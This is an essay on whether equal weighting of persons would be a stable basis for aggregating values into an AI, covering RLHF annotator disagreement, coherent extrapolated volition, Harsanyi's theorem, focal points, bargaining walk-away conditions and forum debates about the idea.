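# Whether equal weighting of persons would be stable in collective AI value aggregation

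## Value aggregation, weights and stability

Value aggregation means combining what many people want, or judge right, into one guide for what an AI does. This requires deciding each person's weight, which is how much their values count relative to other people's. Equal weighting gives everyone the same weight, whatever their wealth, knowledge, power or nationality. Its defenders in AI rest part of their case on the prediction that people who disagree about almost everything else could still settle on equal weights. That prediction would fail if people never settled on equal weights, or if they did and later dropped them. Most of what is known about either failure comes from voting theory, bargaining theory and constitutional history.

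### Two settings

An AI with a single user can follow that user's wishes, but if it has a million users who want incompatible things, its makers need a way to turn their wishes into one course of action.

The problem already arises in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers of language models show human annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives any answer a single score, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators hold different values, fitting the score becomes a form of preference aggregation. Suppose 60 out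 of 100 annotators want a blunt answer to a frightening medical question and 40 want a gentle one. Neither group has made a mistake, but a single score has to rank one answer above the other, so the ranking amounts to a collective decision even if no one thought of it that way.

The other setting is hypothetical but has higher stakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI far more capable than people should do what they would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. In his simplest illustration of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who follows Fred's volition rather than his decision gives him box B. CEV applies the same idea to everyone. The AI predicts people's better-informed wishes, including how those wishes would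 change as people talked to one another, and acts where they agree.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would mostly hold back where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. Arbital's reference page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this with pizza. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings however much they knew. The AI would therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their toppings. The page proposes extrapolating the wishes of all living people with equal weight, but warns against making CEV the goal of anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

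Agreement in CEV depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. So a majority can lose to a minority even if everyone has equal weight, which suggests that "equal weight" has more than one meaning.

### Four meanings of equal weight

Equal weighting of persons can mean at least four things. Suppose three villagers, Ann, Bob and Carol, receive a gift of £30,000, which will pay for a sports hall or a library but not both. Ann and Bob mildly prefer the hall, which is worth 1 point to each of them on some common scale. Carol badly wants the library, which is worth 5 points to her.

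If equal weight means one vote each, the hall wins by two votes to one. If it means adding everyone's preference scores with equal weights, the library wins by 5 points to 2.

Equal weight can also mean equal standing in a bargain, where nobody can impose an outcome and everyone has the same fallback if talks fail. For example, under the random-dictator baseline, the three would draw lots and the winner would decide alone, which gives the hall a two-in-three chance. Ann and Bob would want something in return for giving up that chance, but they might let Carol have her library if she gave way on another matter they cared about. Equal weight can also mean equal shares of resources. Each villager would then get £10,000 to spend as they please, and quite possibly nobody would build anything.

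Egalitarian philosophers similarly disagree about whether a just society would equalise resources, opportunities, welfare or something else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Egalitarianism*, 2025).

CEV falls somewhere between the sum and the bargain. Arbital uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model to explain how strength of feeling could count. Each delegate has a limited stock of influence and may use most of it on the question they care about most. Carol would do well in such a parliament, while Ann, who cares less, might prefer one vote each. Both could sincerely favour equal weight and still want rules that lead to different buildings, so agreeing on the phrase alone would settle little.

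### The anonymity condition

Social choice theory is the formal study of how groups turn individual inputs into collective decisions. Its anonymity condition captures much of what the voting sense and the summing sense have in common. A rule is anonymous if swapping two people's inputs never changes the result, so the result may depend on how many people want something but not on who they are. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each voter *i* casts a vote *v*ᵢ, equal to 1 for one option and −1 for the other, and a rule *f* maps the list of votes to a decision. Anonymity requires *f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) to stay the same under every reordering of the votes.

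Unequal weights usually break the condition. A weighted majority rule counts each vote as +1 for or −1 against, multiplies it by the voter's weight, and passes the proposal if the total is above zero. If three voters have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and only the voter with weight 3 is in favour, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the proposal passes. If that voter trades votes with one of the others, the total becomes −3 + 1 − 1 = −3 and the proposal fails, although one person is still in favour and two are still against.

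However, the condition concerns results rather than the weights themselves, and unequal weights can produce the same results as equal ones. If three voters have weights of 3, 2 and 2, any two outweigh the third, so the outcome is always the same as under one person, one vote.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, handles every combination of votes, treats the two options alike and responds positively when voters change their minds. Economists have argued over the other conditions, but Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues observe that anonymity has gone largely unquestioned.

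Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, question whether AI should satisfy anonymity, the requirement that swapping people's preferences leave the output unchanged. They model a deployed system as a function that takes a query and the stated preferences of everyone with an interest in the answer. Anonymity would rule out weighting countries by population or voters by social class, but it would also rule out giving more say to the people a system affects most, who they think may deserve it. Their other doubt, which is harder to answer, is that a system that ignores everybody is perfectly anonymous, because its output never depends on anyone's preferences. Anonymity is therefore only part of equal weighting, and it also leaves open who should count as a voter.

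### Harsanyi's theorem

Votes record which option people prefer, but not how strongly. Rankings carry a little more information, but Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining everyone's rankings of three or more options into one social ranking can respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that this limit changes once welfare can be compared between people, as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts. That is a reason to work with scores, and the best-known result about scores is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) treat it as the foundation for work on collective decisions that are both rational and democratic.

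The theorem has two main premises. The first is that individuals and the social judge all evaluate gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, weighted by probability. The second is that the judge considers two prospects equally good if they are equally good for each person, and considers one better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. It follows that the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual scores.

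Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this using an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each scores a banana 1 and a coconut 0. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so she scores an apple 0.5. Bob is indifferent between a strawberry and an 80% chance of a banana (again with a coconut otherwise), so he scores a strawberry 0.8. The judge scores whole outcomes in the same way, from 0 when both get coconuts to 1 when both get bananas. What score should the judge give the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

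Compare two coin flips:

- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Each flip gives Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has reason to prefer one flip to the other, so the judge must rate the two flips equally. The judge must also value each flip at the average of its two outcomes, so the score for apple-and-strawberry equals the score for apple-and-coconut plus the score for coconut-and-strawberry. The two people's contributions therefore add up. When Bob gets a coconut either way, the judge has to follow Ann's scale, so her contribution is 0.5 × *w*, where *w* is the judge's score for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, Bob's contribution is 0.8 × *v*, where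 *v* is the score for the reverse. The total is 0.5*w* + 0.8*v*.

The argument requires only that *w* and *v* be positive and sum to 1, so two judges can satisfy every premise and still choose different weights. A judge who thinks the two lopsided outcomes equally good sets both at 0.5 and arrives at 0.65, while a judge who favours Ann might choose 0.9 and 0.1 and arrive at 0.53.

A more basic problem than missing premises about fairness is that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Doubling all of Ann's scores and halving her weight leaves every ranking unchanged, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can always build the weights into the scales, so that the sum looks unweighted. "Equal coefficients" therefore has no definite meaning until someone puts different people's scores on a common scale, a step called normalisation. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces this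 indeterminacy to the choice of common unit, since many choices are valid and each brings its own set of weights.

Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorems only represent a ranking in a convenient form and have little ethical content. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) responded by assuming an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless options and showing that an observer who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum, whose weights need not be equal. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reaches equal weights by adding further conditions, including one that lets the planner ignore preferences over infeasible options, but anyone who wants unequal weights can reject one of these conditions.

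The post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* presents the theorem as a warning to CEV designers that an AI that maximises expected utility, but not any weighted sum of people's utilities, can choose something that everyone likes less than an available alternative. This is a good argument for having weights but not for making them equal, since even a sum that gives one person all the weight avoids that outcome.

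### Focal points and the rival weightings

If the mathematics doesn't determine the weights, people have to settle them some other way. They might use a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option people converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. The American Economic Association describes an informal survey in which he asked students how they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating beforehand. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, though noon's only advantage over one o'clock is that it stands out.

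Schelling thought the same mechanism operates when people can talk. In most bargains, both sides prefer a range of deals to no deal, and how far each side gives way depends on how far it expects the other to. According to the summary of his argument in *anchoring for coordination*, an agreement is stable when neither side expects the other to concede any more. A conspicuous division can create that expectation, and Arbital's page claims that the option of extrapolating everyone alive is conspicuous in this way.

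Other weightings can also be defended as natural. Weighting by population gives a group, such as a state, votes in proportion to its headcount. Weighting by stake gives a party votes in proportion to what it contributes or owns. Weighting by merit gives votes in proportion to competence or virtue.

### Four questions about stability

A weighting is stable if the people who live under it have no motive to replace it or no means of doing so. Stability can be tested with four questions, and a weighting can pass on some and fail on others.

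Does anyone do better by walking away? The answer depends on each party's outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses the agreement and acts alone or fights. Among three parties an equal share is 33.3%. Suppose one of them has a 60% chance of winning a fight that would destroy half the prize. It expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so it accepts the equal share. If the fight would destroy only a fifth of the prize, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and it refuses. In general, a party with a chance *p* of winning a fight that destroys a fraction *c* of the prize will accept an equal share among *n* parties when

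*p*(1 − *c*) ≤ 1/*n*.

A party with a 60% chance of winning prefers to fight if fighting would destroy less than about 44% of the prize.

The inequality assumes that losers get nothing and that a party who accepts the equal share will actually receive it. It also uses the party's own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If three parties each think they have a 45% chance of winning a fight that destroys a fifth of the prize, each expects to get 36% of the original prize by fighting. That is more than an equal third, so all three refuse to share equally, even though their estimates add up to 135% and cannot all be right.

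The most important assumption is that value is proportional to share. Many people would get most of what they want from a modest share of a very large prize. If value grows only with the square root of the share, the party that refused above now accepts, because √(1/3), or about 0.58, is more than 0.6 × √0.8, or about 0.54. Other preferences have the opposite effect. A commenter on the Harsanyi post imagined two agents, one that wants at least 90% of the universe made into paperclips and another that wants at least 90% made into staples. Anything less is worthless to them, and each has a 30% chance of winning a fight. Under the inequality, both should accept half the universe, because 30% is less than 50%, but they fight because half is worth nothing to either.

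Both agents would agree to toss a coin for the whole universe, which gives each a 50% chance of getting it. The walk-away test conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem here, because an AI that maximises a weighted sum can never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. With equal weights, it is indifferent among all paperclips, all staples and the toss, so it has no reason of its own to toss the coin. In the same discussion, another commenter suggested that the agents toss first and then build an AI for whichever side wins, which works only if the loser cannot back out afterwards.

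An agreement on equal shares can fail even when every party is too weak to leave alone, because two of them together may be strong enough. A group of *k* parties out of *n* stays if *p*(1 − *c*) is no more than *k*/*n*, where *p* is the group's joint chance of winning a conflict and *c* is the fraction of the prize that the conflict destroys. Suppose three parties each have a one-in-three chance of winning a free-for-all that destroys a fifth of the prize. Each expects about 27% from fighting, so each accepts an equal share. But if two of them together have an 85% chance of beating the other, they jointly expect 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, slightly more than the two-thirds that equal shares would give them, and the agreement fails.

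Votes can replace force in such deals. Suppose three people divide £100 by majority vote, with one vote each. An even split loses to a division of 60, 40 and 0, which two of them prefer. That division loses to 0, 60 and 40, which loses to 40, 0 and 60, which loses to 60, 40 and 0. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle, in which each option loses to another by a majority, in 1785. Equal votes alone therefore do not protect equal shares, or any other division, from being outvoted.

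Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if it would survive a vote on replacing it, held under the rule itself. A rule that requires *s* of *n* votes for a change is self-stable if, for every alternative threshold, fewer than *s* voters prefer the alternative. California's two-thirds requirement for approving school bonds failed a similar test. A simple majority could amend the requirement, and in 2000 Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote.

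In Barberà and Jackson's model, voters know how likely they are to favour change but not what future proposals will be. In one example, four cautious voters each have a 1% chance of wanting a given change, and six eager voters each have a 99% chance. The cautious voters prefer a threshold of 8 votes out of 10, and the eager voters prefer 4. Simple majority rule, a threshold of 6, is unstable because the six eager voters have just enough votes to lower it to 4. A threshold of 4 is also unstable because the four cautious voters can then raise it. Only thresholds of 7 and 8 are stable. In another example, with five voters, no threshold is stable. Using majority rule for ordinary business and requiring unanimity to change that rule is stable in every society they model.

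In these results, Barberà and Jackson give everyone an equal vote and vary only the threshold. They say the Council of the European Union, whose members differ in population, and the International Monetary Fund, whose members differ in contributions, need their own analysis. The definition of self-stability also applies to weights. If five people hold equal votes and a majority can change the weights, three of them can vote to double their own, but they cannot if a change requires all five to agree. Under majority rule, a person who holds three out of five votes can block every attempt to take them away, so self-stability is not a sign of fairness. Barberà and Jackson also mention a related theorem by Koray about a stricter test, in which a rule must select itself from among all the alternatives. If preferences are varied enough, only dictatorial rules pass this test.

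People may accept a rule because they cannot yet tell how it will treat them, and then stop supporting it once they learn. In Barberà and Jackson's model, if all voters have the same chance of favouring change, they all accept simple majority rule, however high or low that chance is, because each expects to be on the larger side. If ten such voters then discover that four of them are cautious about change and six are eager for it, the rule they all supported is voted out at the next vote.

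Something similar could happen with an AI that is a good bet for everyone in advance but will disappoint some people. One commenter on the Harsanyi post noted that each person would then have a reason to study the design more closely and, if they found they were going to lose, to try to shut the project down. Preventing this would require that nobody could predict who would lose, even if they knew every detail of how the AI worked.

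Changes in circumstances can undo an agreement, as can changes in knowledge. A party with a 50% chance of winning a fight that destroys half the prize expects 25% from fighting, so it accepts an offer of a third. If its chance grows to 70%, it expects 35% and refuses the same offer. Time can also help an agreement, since parties who overrated their strength may find that out, and parties more readily expect a division to continue once it has held for years. If developers retrain a language model every few months, people can renegotiate each person's weight each time. With CEV, nearly all of the learning and adjusting would have to happen before launch, because an AI that powerful, if it worked as intended, would leave parties little to gain by walking away.

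## The argument that people would settle on equal weight

Yudkowsky's case for giving every living person the same weight is about preventing a fight as much as about fairness. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV should give nobody alive today a motive to fight over how the AI starts out. On Arbital, he later described what he wanted to avoid as a "slap-fight" over who gets to rule the world. His argument has three premises, and a later defender added a fourth:

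- Before an AI has worked out anyone's extrapolated wishes, nobody can give other people a reason to favour one person's wishes over their own.
- A fight over control could cost everyone far more than a compromise.
- Equal weight for all living people is the most obvious compromise.
- A simple rule is easier to check than a complicated one.

### Advice with the names removed

Yudkowsky explains the first premise with the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Each would object if the other's figure were built into an AI, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, since each expects it to confirm their own answer. Yudkowsky thinks people with different values could agree on CEV in a similar way, and more easily before the AI has produced any answers.

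The physicists disagree about a fact, and disagreements about values may work differently. Yudkowsky grants that two people, Alice and Bob, might expect their wishes to differ even after extrapolation. Suppose Alice asks Carol to support an AI that follows Alice's extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's. Carol has no reason to agree unless she thinks Alice's wishes will turn out closer to her own than Bob's will. If Carol decides on that basis, she may as well ask for her own wishes to count too, and so may everyone else.

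This argument works only if Carol cannot guess whose wishes will resemble hers, but in practice she knows a lot about other people's religion, nationality and politics. If 60% of people share Carol's religion and expect it to survive extrapolation, they could agree to count only one another, which would raise each member's weight by two-thirds. They would not need to know exactly what the AI will conclude to see the advantage.

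In 2004, Yudkowsky tried to rule out such deals by asking what people would advise if their names were removed from the advice. He imagined a man who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Nobody else would advise the programmers to listen to this man, and the programmers would remove his name from any advice he gave. Yudkowsky asked what general policy the man would then recommend.

Yudkowsky applied the same test to enemies. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI who are cautious enough to doubt their own wisdom. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same work. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would refuse. The most they can usefully ask is that he extrapolate the volition of the whole world, Muslims included, and to be consistent they should do the same.

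Removing names from proposed rules excludes "Carol decides" but not "wealth decides", which still favours Carol if she is rich. Rules that favour the learned, the devout or the well armed also pass. The test therefore excludes personal privilege without establishing equal weight. It also constrains only people who agree to apply it. Yudkowsky set aside projects whose leaders simply want to take over the world, then said he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over.

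### Five rival claimants

A commenter on Arbital's page agreed that Alice might have no moral argument for privileging her own wishes, but said people could still argue about the weights. The commenter gave each of Yudkowsky's characters a proposal. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to people's current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for everyone who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thought none of these was a strong focal point, and that there were many more like them.

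The existence of rivals alone does not show this. Schelling's students could have argued for one o'clock at Grand Central, and many still chose noon. But they lost nothing by giving up one o'clock, whereas Carol would lose nearly all her influence under Alice's rule. It is partly an empirical question whether a conspicuous option still attracts people who would do better under another one, and economists have studied it in bargaining experiments.

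Alice, Bob and Dennis all want equal weight but disagree about who should have it. Yudkowsky defends Alice's boundary partly on the practical grounds that the living, unlike the dead, can protest or withdraw their support. That reasoning supports Alice's proposal against Dennis's but weakens it against Carol's, because a rich investor can withdraw far more support than a farm labourer can. It also doesn't explain why infants and uncontacted tribes should count. Yudkowsky includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and because exceptions would complicate the boundary.

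The commenter's second objection is more damaging. If the purpose of equal weight is to get people to cooperate, the obvious approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weight would instead take away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people whose cooperation an AI project needs.

The commenter also imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. They could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everything as it is, and people could justifiably object to either. Keeping the existing distribution is therefore also a focal point, and people who benefit from it have an obvious reason to prefer it.

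Yudkowsky replied in one line that he doubted his answer would satisfy the commenter, and pointed to two sections he had added to the page. In one, he explains why powerless people should count. In the other, he considers the case where most of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and suggests letting the project's contributors veto the result. A veto would give contributors some protection but would not restore the influence they would lose.

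Even if everyone settled on equal weight, a selfish majority might later abandon it, as Yudkowsky recognized in 2004. CEV is only a starting procedure, and people's extrapolated wishes can rewrite it. If 80% of humanity formed one bloc, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility but declined to forbid it in advance, because programmers who fixed the outcome would themselves be taking over the world. He would let them stop the process but not direct its outcome. Anyone who expects to be in the 20% therefore has a reason to oppose equal weight from the beginning.

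### One share in eight billion

The walk-away condition, *p*(1 − *c*) ≤ 1/*n*, shows how much influence the powerful would have to give up. With eight billion people, an equal share, 1/*n*, is 0.000000000125 of the prize. Someone with a 1% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 90% of the prize still expects 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the original prize from fighting, which is eight million times an equal share. With the same chance of winning, they would accept the equal share only if fighting left no more than one part in 80 million of the prize.

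This treats weight as a share of resources and assumes that value is proportional to the share. A square-root curve was enough to preserve the agreement among three parties, but with eight billion people, value has to rise steeply at first and then flatten almost completely. One simple curve with this shape gives a share *s* the value *s*/(*s* + *h*), where *h* is the share that gives someone half of everything they could want. The table assumes that a fight destroys half the prize and that losers get nothing.

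| How value grows with the share | Highest chance of winning at which a person accepts an equal share |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 1 in 4 billion |
| With the square root of the share | about 1 in 63,000 |
| Half satisfied by one hundred-millionth of the prize | about 1.2% |
| Half satisfied by one eight-billionth | 50% |
| Half satisfied by one trillionth | about 99% |

The size of the prize makes the last row less strange. If the prize is the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars, an equal share is a dozen stars or more. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life for themselves and their family would gain almost nothing from a larger share, so they would accept an equal one even if they were nearly certain to win.

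The commenter on Arbital's page anticipated this reply. It works for people who want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. Someone who wants as many flourishing civilisations or converts as possible can always use more stars.

Most people probably have both kinds of wish, in which case abundance supports equal weight only if they fear losing what they already have. Suppose a comfortable life makes up 90% of what someone wants, and the other 10% grows in proportion to their share of the universe. An equal share provides the comfortable life and almost nothing else, so it is worth about 0.9. If losers get nothing, a person with a 60% chance of winning a fight that destroys a fifth of the resources expects 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.59, and accepts the equal share. They refuse it if losers keep their comfortable lives, because the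 same fight is then worth 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.95.

The other thing that could make a tiny share acceptable is the risk of ruin, for example if rival projects cut corners and build an AI that kills everyone. If ruin is no worse than an ordinary defeat, it has to be almost certain before a party would accept such a share. A party that would otherwise have an even chance of winning the whole prize would refuse an equal share unless the chance of escaping ruin were below one in four billion.

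But most people would consider ruin much worse than defeat. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and ruin −1. If a fight ends in ruin with probability *r* and otherwise offers an even chance of victory, its expected value is 0.5(1 − *r*) − *r*, which is negative when *r* is above 1/3. The party would then prefer any share, however small, to a fight.

A stronger party that fears ruin also prefers an unequal deal to a fight, and so do weaker parties. Fear of ruin gives them a reason to agree on something, but a party that seems less afraid than the others can demand more. This fear is therefore not enough to make people settle on equal weight. They also have to expect one another to treat equal weight as the only deal worth proposing.

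Equal weight is easier to accept for governments that bargain for large populations. Under equal weight, a country of 400 million people holds 5% of the total. If value is proportional to the share and the country has a 40% chance of winning a fight, it accepts only if fighting would destroy at least seven-eighths of the prize. A country of 1.6 billion with the same chance holds 20%, and accepts if fighting would destroy at least half. This assumes each government wants influence for all its citizens. A ruler who wants personal influence would get only one share in eight billion under equal weight, and the 5,000 employees of an AI company would together get one part in 1.6 million.

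The commenter's alternative, giving everyone enough influence to keep them from defecting, is arithmetically possible if value is proportional to the share, each party acts alone and the parties agree about their chances of winning. A party with probability *p* of winning a fight that destroys a fraction *c* of the prize can expect to get *p*(1 − *c*) by fighting. Since the parties' chances cannot add up to more than 100%, giving each party that share takes no more than 1 − *c* of the weight. If a fight would destroy 90% of the prize, 10% of the weight is enough to satisfy everyone with a chance of winning, and the other 90% could be divided equally among all living people. The more destructive a fight would be, the closer this mixed rule comes to equal weight. However, the powerful parties might divide the 90% among themselves, since people with no chance of winning cannot credibly threaten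 to fight.

### The 2025 exchange

In 2025, commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about how likely such a deal is, under *Moral Alignment*, a post in favour of making AI good for all sentient beings. One commenter told the post's supporters that they were confusing morality with game theory. On this view, CEV includes humans because humans control what AI systems will care about and have to coordinate with one another. Animals would get their share through the people who care about them.

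Another commenter pointed out that if weight depends on who has to coordinate, heads of state and employees of AI companies will get far more of it than anyone else. The sceptic expected a few powerful people, some of them acting for nations, to negotiate an ad hoc distribution. The sceptic knew of no bargaining problem that anyone had solved by weighting everyone in the world equally, and thought the idea too implausible to discuss as a practical solution.

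The defender argued that "each alive human one vote" was still the most obvious option, and that a fight would be so much worse than any reasonable allocation that the details of the allocation hardly mattered. The defender would switch to a more obvious option if someone found one, but feared that complicated proposals would leave people arguing over which to choose while they raced to build the AI first. The defender also doubted that powerful parties could impose very unequal weights without others panicking and joining the race.

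Someone who thinks the details hardly matter should also accept the sceptic's ad hoc deal if that is the one on offer. The defence therefore depends on the prediction that unequal deals would break down. Another participant challenged this prediction and asked whether anyone had even a semi-rigorous case for a 50% chance that racing would sacrifice the future, but nobody in the exchange supplied one.

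The defender's argument about auditing gives stronger support to equal weight in particular. The parties eventually have to write whatever they agree on into the AI's instructions, and everyone will want to check them. The defender thought this would push the parties towards simple principles.

Equal weight does have some advantage as a simple rule, because any exception is visibly a breach. If the agreed rule is instead a negotiated table that gives one country 6.2% and another 4.9%, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a later change to 6.5% is a correction or a breach. But the table is also easy to read, and "obey the president" is simpler than either. Equal weight is also harder to apply than to state. Arbital's page concedes that even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden when applied to extrapolating a person. An inspector could confirm that the instructions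 give everyone a weight of 1 and still not know whether the extrapolation treats them alike.

The defender also expected AI systems to do some of the bargaining, and guessed that well-aligned ones would favour very obvious solutions. For example, the defender thought Claude, Anthropic's model, would choose cosmopolitan instructions, though its present character was only weak evidence of what it would be like after much more training. If AI mediators favour equal weight, that may reflect their developers' choices, and a party that dislikes the recommendation can ask for a different mediator.

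The exchange then turned to democracy. One argument was that much of the world is already governed by something close to one person, one vote, so equal weighting would be a relatively small further step and should not be dismissed. The sceptic had already answered that most democracies do not weight everyone equally even internally. Someone else observed that no country holds a referendum on launching nuclear weapons. The defender replied that a launch decision leaves no time for a vote, whereas people could take much longer over an AI's values. Someone responded that referendums are rare on any subject, and that a small elite usually wins votes or money and then does what it likes.

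The most serious challenge was about why democracy spread. One commenter attributed it to the self-interest of governments, mainly Western ones. In this view, human labour and ideas were too valuable to waste, so countries that let their people flourish gained a small advantage that compounded. The commenter offered China as a counterexample. Around 2000, American leaders including President Bill Clinton predicted that trade would make China both richer and more democratic, and many people thought Japan and South Korea had shown how this would happen. China became much richer without becoming a democracy, and its government used new technology to watch its citizens more closely.

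One country is not enough to show why democracy spreads, and Japan and South Korea are still evidence for the other side. But the mechanism fits the walk-away condition. When workers can strike or emigrate, anyone who excludes them risks losing their labour and so has more to lose from a fight. If AI does their work, that risk is much smaller. Noosphere89, a LessWrong user, thinks there is a real likelihood that human labour, and human existence more generally, will come to have zero or even negative economic value, for instance if adding a person to a company of AIs makes the company worse.

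The timing of an agreement therefore matters. Ordinary people have more bargaining power while economies still need them, but an agreement made then has to survive after that power is gone. On Arbital's page, Yudkowsky suggests setting up commitments, or checks and balances, before anyone builds the AI, so that whoever eventually controls it still carries out CEV. These commitments would have to bind people who had become much more powerful than the people they made them to.

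### Shared power and gains from trade

*Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a different argument for spreading power widely. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, even though everyone would gain if they all paid. Forethought argues that when more people share power, they can gain more from agreeing to fund such goods together.

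In its simplest example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of happy civilisations, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

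A second example gives 10 billion people $100 trillion to spend. Each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is their spending on basic needs, *y* is their spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. If each person has $10,000 and acts alone, they spend $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on simulations. A dollar spent on the shared good would bring the buyer far too little. If everyone agrees to contribute together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person instead of the 0.025 they would get from simulations. They now spend $100 each on basic needs and put everything else, $99 trillion in total, into the shared good. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

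An AI that added up everyone's scores with equal weights would reach the same result without any trading, because a dollar of the shared good adds 0.05 to the sum, counting everyone's small benefit, while a dollar of simulations adds 0.025. If one person had all the weight, the AI would spend $400 on that person's basic needs and the rest on their simulations.

This is a strong reason for people who already have equal power to coordinate, but a much weaker reason for the powerful to share. In the second example, a single ruler gets a utility of about 2.5 trillion from spending the $100 trillion alone, compared with 505 as one of 10 billion equals. A ruler with these preferences would not give up power for the trade.

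The argument also works with some unequal weights. If everyone values their private projects *R* times as much as the shared good, a person gains from a complete switch only if they hold less than 1/*R* of the resources. In the second example *R* is 5 billion, so anyone who holds more than one five-billionth of the total would rather keep their money. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. With a ratio of 5,000, the switch would be worthwhile even if ten thousand people shared all the power equally and the other eight billion had none.

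The gains also depend on people contributing. Each person would most like everyone else to pay while they keep their own money, and Forethought found no voluntary contract that reliably prevents this. It therefore favours spreading power widely, with governments that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Where nobody can enforce contributions, spreading power can make things worse. If people value extra private spending less the more they already have, a single ruler soon runs out of private uses for money and may fund more shared goods than billions of people with unmet wants would.

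Forethought also considers people who give a fixed fraction of their income to moral causes regardless of how much good each dollar does, which is roughly how people behave now. For them, neither spreading power more widely nor coordinating better changes the total they give. The goals people share might also be bad. People could cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or a billion nationalists could find it more rewarding to trade with one another than with the rest of the world.

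Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, a theory under which even a dictator might fund shared goods. It holds that in a large enough universe, a person's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. A dictator who accepted this might give up private projects, expecting many distant counterparts to do the same. The gains from trade would then depend much less on how people on Earth divide power.

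## Equal division in bargaining experiments

Economists have tested focal points in bargaining since the 1970s, usually by offering two strangers a small prize if they can agree on how to divide it.

### Shared cues

In Schelling's theory, a focal point doesn't have to be fair. He imagined two army commanders who would each rather stop advancing than fight, but who cannot talk to each other. If there is a river between them, each can guess that the other will stop there, because no other place stands out as much. Schelling thought a commander would stop at the river even if it left him with far less land, because he would expect his opponent to hold the river and to expect him to give way.

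Schelling expected such cues to work in open negotiations too. If talks have a deadline, each side must make its final offer at the last moment without hearing the other's. If both sides know which division would stand out at that moment, neither has any reason to accept a smaller share earlier.

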